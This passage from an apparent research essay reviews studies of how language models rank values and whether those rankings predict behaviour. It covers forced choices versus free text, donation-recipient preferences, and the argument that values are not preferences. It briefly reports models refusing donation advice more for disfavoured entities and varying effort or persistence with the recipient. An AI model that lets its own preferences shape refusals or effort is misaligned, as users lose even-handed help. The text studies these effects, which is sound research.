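Most measurements of language models force a choice between two options, but models in use mostly write free text and carry out tasks. In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (2025), Andy Liu and colleagues generated scenarios in which values conflict and compared models' forced choices with their free-text responses. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a shift from "protective" values towards "personal" ones when models responded in free text. Weights on protective values estimated from multiple-choice questions may therefore be too high for predicting free text.

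Mahajan and colleagues tested another effect of forcing a choice. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and to resolve 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted, then checked whether the two rankings matched. Some models' rankings matched much better when they could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The models gave these answers to at least 48% of the abstract questions, so a forced choice would have recorded many preferences that they did not otherwise express.

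When models could also decline to take sides in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Their rankings then rested on the few dilemmas they still decided, so the drop doesn't show that their values are inconsistent. But it does mean that an exchange rate from forced choices can describe trade-offs that a model would decline to make if it could. Putting a model's own stated ranking into its instructions didn't reliably improve the match, and for many models made it worse.

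Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested whether models' preferences predict their behaviour in separate prompts. They asked five frontier models which recipient they preferred in each of the 2,556 possible pairs of 72 potential donation recipients. They converted the choices into Elo scores, using a rating system for paired contests that resembles the Bradley-Terry model, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour.

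| Behaviour | Relation to the preference scores |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to earn an entity a donation | Better for preferred entities in two models, worse in one, no significant relation in two |
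| Completing agentic tasks to earn an entity a donation | No significant effect in any model |

The relation weakens as the behaviour gets less like the original question. Advising on a donation is another forced choice between the same pairs, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own preferences. On the reading questions, even the model with the strongest relation answered 89.5% correctly for its favourite entities and 88.9% for its least favourite.

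The null result on agentic tasks is weak evidence. The researchers used only each model's five most and five least preferred entities, with 53 tasks from one benchmark and 16 from another. If we treat the runs as independent and assume a success rate of about half, the smallest gaps the study could reliably detect were about five percentage points on one benchmark and ten on the other. An effect as small as the one on reading questions would have gone unnoticed. Betley and colleagues did find that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation. Persistence may reveal preferences that don't show up in success rates, since a model can try harder without succeeding more often.

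*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares weights instead of rankings. It estimates how much weight models put on a partner's payoff, the environment and inequality, first from standard one-off questions and then from their moves in strategic games. The weights on the partner's payoff and the environment were both larger in the questions. The environmental weight was high for every model in the questions and much lower in the games, while the weight on inequality was close to zero in both. An analyst who wants to predict behaviour in a given setting, such as a game, should therefore estimate at least some of the weights in that setting.

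### The objection that values are not preferences

Weights that pass every test might still not be values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this substitution is a mistake, because people construct preferences from reasons and values, and the results depend on context. A single utility number also loses the content of concepts such as kindness or cruelty, which both describe an action and give a reason for or against it.

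They add that some values may be *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no exchange rate. Someone may be unable to rank a patient with three children against one who would live ten years longer, yet not regard them as equally deserving. Forced choices hide the difference between incommensurability and indifference, because both can produce an even split between the options.

A small improvement to one option can show whether a person who splits evenly between two answers values them equally. If the answers are tied and the helpfulness weight is 0.4, three extra points of helpfulness should raise an answer's share from 50% to 77%. If the person still splits evenly, yet responds to helpfulness in other comparisons, the original split was not a tie in utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that allow for gaps in a person's preferences, for example by giving each option a range of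 utilities or several separate ones.

A defender of value weights can accept most of this. A weight can usefully summarise how a person's reasons affect a certain set of choices, even if it isn't a basic fact about their mind, and held-out choices show how well the summary predicts. The people in the energy study may have formed their preferences during the survey, but the logit predicted most of their held-out choices.

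The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning rewards from choices for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against one another. They reject it for setting the goals of a general assistant, which they think should follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have agreed on. Weights could still help to check such an assistant. If the agreed standard forbids trading privacy for convenience, an analyst can offer the assistant larger and larger gains in convenience and see whether it accepts the trade.
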